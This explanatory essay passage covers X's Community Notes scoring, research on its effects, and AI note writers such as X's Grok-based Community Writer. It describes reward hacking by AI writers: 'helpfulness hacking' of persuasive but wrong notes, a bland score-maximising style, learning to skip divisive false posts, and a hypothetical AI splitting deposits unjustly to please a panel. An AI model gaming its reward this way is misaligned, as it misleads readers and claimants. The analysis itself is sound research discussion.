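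Wojcik and colleagues tested whether notes change what people believe. They showed misleading posts to Twitter users, some of whom also saw a note. In an April 2022 survey, people who saw a note that the new method had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old vote count. But the researchers had used that earlier survey to choose among several scoring methods, so the 41% for the method they chose is probably too high, and the April survey didn't include notes chosen by the old vote count for comparison.

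The earlier survey also suggests that discounting sides works as intended. Democrats found the new method's choices about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful.

Notes also change behaviour. When Twitter randomly hid notes from some users, those who could see them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. A later paper cited by Miller and colleagues, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter et al., 2025), found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one whose notes had stayed private.

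These findings cover only posts that got a note in time for it to matter. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no evidence that introducing the programme reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and suggests that notes may arrive too late. Posts get most of their views in the first few hours, but ISD, a research organization, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note. In ISD's sample of widely shared false claims during two hurricanes in 2024, only 10% received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

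### Accurate notes that never appear

In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated his rivals' totals a minute before his, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt received 21,870 votes in that count, more than either of his main rivals.

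DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim. X showed none of the 60, even though most had plenty of ratings.

In the library example, suppose five left-leaning raters call the plain note helpful and five right-leaning raters call it unhelpful because they don't want the post corrected. The note's own term falls from 0.50 to 0.30, the same as the insulting note's, so the formula can't distinguish a partisan note from an accurate one that a party refuses to accept.

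DiResta calls this a veto. The notes and statuses she worked from don't show how each side voted, but partisan disagreement is the most likely explanation for so many well-sourced notes failing to reach consensus. Eight notes defending the rumour also failed, so the veto worked in both directions. Wojcik and colleagues set a demanding standard because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. That makes sense for a single note, but when the standard blocks every note on a false post, the post goes uncorrected.

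Coordinated rating is another weakness. If a group always rates notes in one party's favor, the formula treats much of its preference as a viewpoint and discounts it. But the 2022 version has only one dimension for viewpoints, which captures the divide between left and right. If people from both parties owned the same cryptocurrency and agreed to mark down every note that criticized it, the formula would attribute their low ratings to faults in the notes, because their shared stake cuts across politics.

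*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that biased raters can manipulate the system. Indicator has reported at least one attempt, a "pro-Conservative influence operation" on Community Notes, in an investigation linked from its *AI Community Notes tracker*. One possible defence is to give reliable raters more weight. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the model gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, and proposes taking each rater's quality into account.

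### AI writers join the volunteers

X opened the programme to AI note writers in 2025 and admitted the first on 2 September. They can propose notes, but only people can rate notes. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, 24 AI accounts had written 31,464 notes by the end of March 2026. X showed 18.0% of these, compared with 8.9% of the notes people wrote.

Those percentages come from different sets of posts. Li and Bakker made a closer comparison by running their own AI writer for three months. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. But AI writers had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually came later and gathered fewer ratings, and the penalty in the formula holds down the score of a note with few ratings.

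Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes now scored slightly higher on average, at 0.21 against 0.18. In the full set of ratings, people in the political centre rated AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. This advantage shrank towards both extremes, more steeply on the right.

Raters praised AI notes more often than human notes for good sources and unbiased language, and the websites the AI notes cited also scored higher in an outside rating. But people who found fault with a note called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones, so the higher ratings don't show that the AI was more accurate. These critics were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion as though it were a factual claim.

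### Training a writer on the community's ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the ratings to train AI writers through "reinforcement learning from community feedback." A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The developer would use these predictions to calculate the expected value of the note's own term, i_n, and use that as the reward.

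In the library example, rewarding the average rating would favour the insulting note (0.80 against 0.70), while rewarding the note's own term would favour the plain one (0.50 against 0.30). Unlike a penalty on agreement, the second reward doesn't require anyone to label which claims are false.

It would still reward what raters believe. Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes, warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which an AI learns to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. A capable model could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, and volunteers might not notice the errors. Discounting each rater's side wouldn't help if both sides were fooled. The padded peer reviews had a similar effect on people with no stake in the papers.

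Li and colleagues also expect that an AI trained only to maximize the predicted score would settle on a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest also rewarding some experimentation with style and framing. AI writers could produce more notes than volunteers can rate, and human writers might lose interest. To help raters spot errors, one AI could criticize a note while another defends it.

By 2026, X had put much of this idea into use. Miller and colleagues describe the Community Writer, which drafts notes with two versions of Grok, a language model. One version, CN Grok, received extra training on Community Notes data, including what people had found helpful. Another customized Grok model predicts whether a draft will earn helpful status, and the system discards drafts that seem unlikely to. Miller and colleagues only outline the training, so it's unclear how closely the reward follows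 the proposal.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those X showed, while using only 22% of volunteers' ratings. The number of notes X showed each day rose 86% between the launch of AI writers and September 2026. People still contribute a lot, and 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI note.

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible Community Notes, according to Indicator. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six dominant AI writers. Volunteers still decide whether X shows these notes, but they are increasingly judging X's own work.

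### Learning which posts to leave alone

AI writers have reason to be selective, because X bases their daily limit on a score, which is the number of their notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the total. A writer with a score of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. One version of the score excludes notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict, so that writers aren't penalized for correcting obscure posts.

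The Community Writer saves volunteers' time by predicting which posts are likely to get a helpful note and skipping most of the others. After submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings if success looks unlikely.

This is sensible because volunteers' time is scarce, but the system may also learn to avoid divisive subjects. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to avoid edits that might earn a bad score. Miller and colleagues count a skipped post as a mistake only if someone else's note on it was later rated helpful. By that measure, skipping every post about Pratt's missing votes would have been correct. The paper doesn't report how often the Community Writer skips false posts because the raters would disagree. X could check this by having independent fact-checkers review a sample of skipped posts.

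In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which ask volunteers for suggestions as well as votes. Grok drafts each note and revises it using raters' comments. De and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context, and rarely adopted subjective judgments about policy. The notes generally became more helpful with revision, but X showed them less often than other notes, partly because too few people rated them.

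One early Collaborative Note about Pratt confirmed that the screenshot was real but did not correct the false claim. A later version was accurate, but it never reached consensus either.

### Which other rulings the method suits

The scoring formula is no use on a single applicant's rating of her own denial, because her thumbs-down is only one number and her leniency, her viewpoint, the ruling's viewpoint and the ruling's own term are all unknown. The 2022 algorithm would have excluded her rating anyway, because it required at least ten ratings from each person and five for each note.

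The method needs people who want different results to rate many of the same rulings. If each applicant rates only her own claim, a million ratings won't solve the problem, because no two people will have rated the same ruling and there will be no disagreements from which to estimate anyone's side. Even if the agency showed each ruling to twenty applicants, they might all prefer approvals.

Tenancy disputes could meet those conditions. Suppose a deposit scheme recruits twenty landlords and twenty tenants to rate anonymized rulings by an AI. None of them would have a claim to the deposit in dispute, but each would have an interest in how such cases usually turn out. Once they had rated enough rulings, the formula could estimate how strongly each rater favours landlords or tenants. The developer could then reward rulings that both groups respect, including those that explain clearly to a losing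 tenant why she must pay for a damaged carpet.

But some correct rulings would divide the panel. If the lease clearly gives the whole £800 to the tenant, most landlords might object to that ruling, while landlords and tenants might both accept an unjustified split of £400 each. An AI trained on the panel's scores could learn to split the money whenever it expected a dispute. X can leave a disputed note unpublished, whereas the deposit scheme has to give the money to somebody. A developer could count agreement across the panel in a ruling's favour, but shouldn't count disagreement against it.

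The method is therefore most useful when there is no agreed way to check the answer and when a ruling is good partly because opposing groups accept it. A ruling on a savings limit doesn't need a panel of forty people, because one independent rater can check it.
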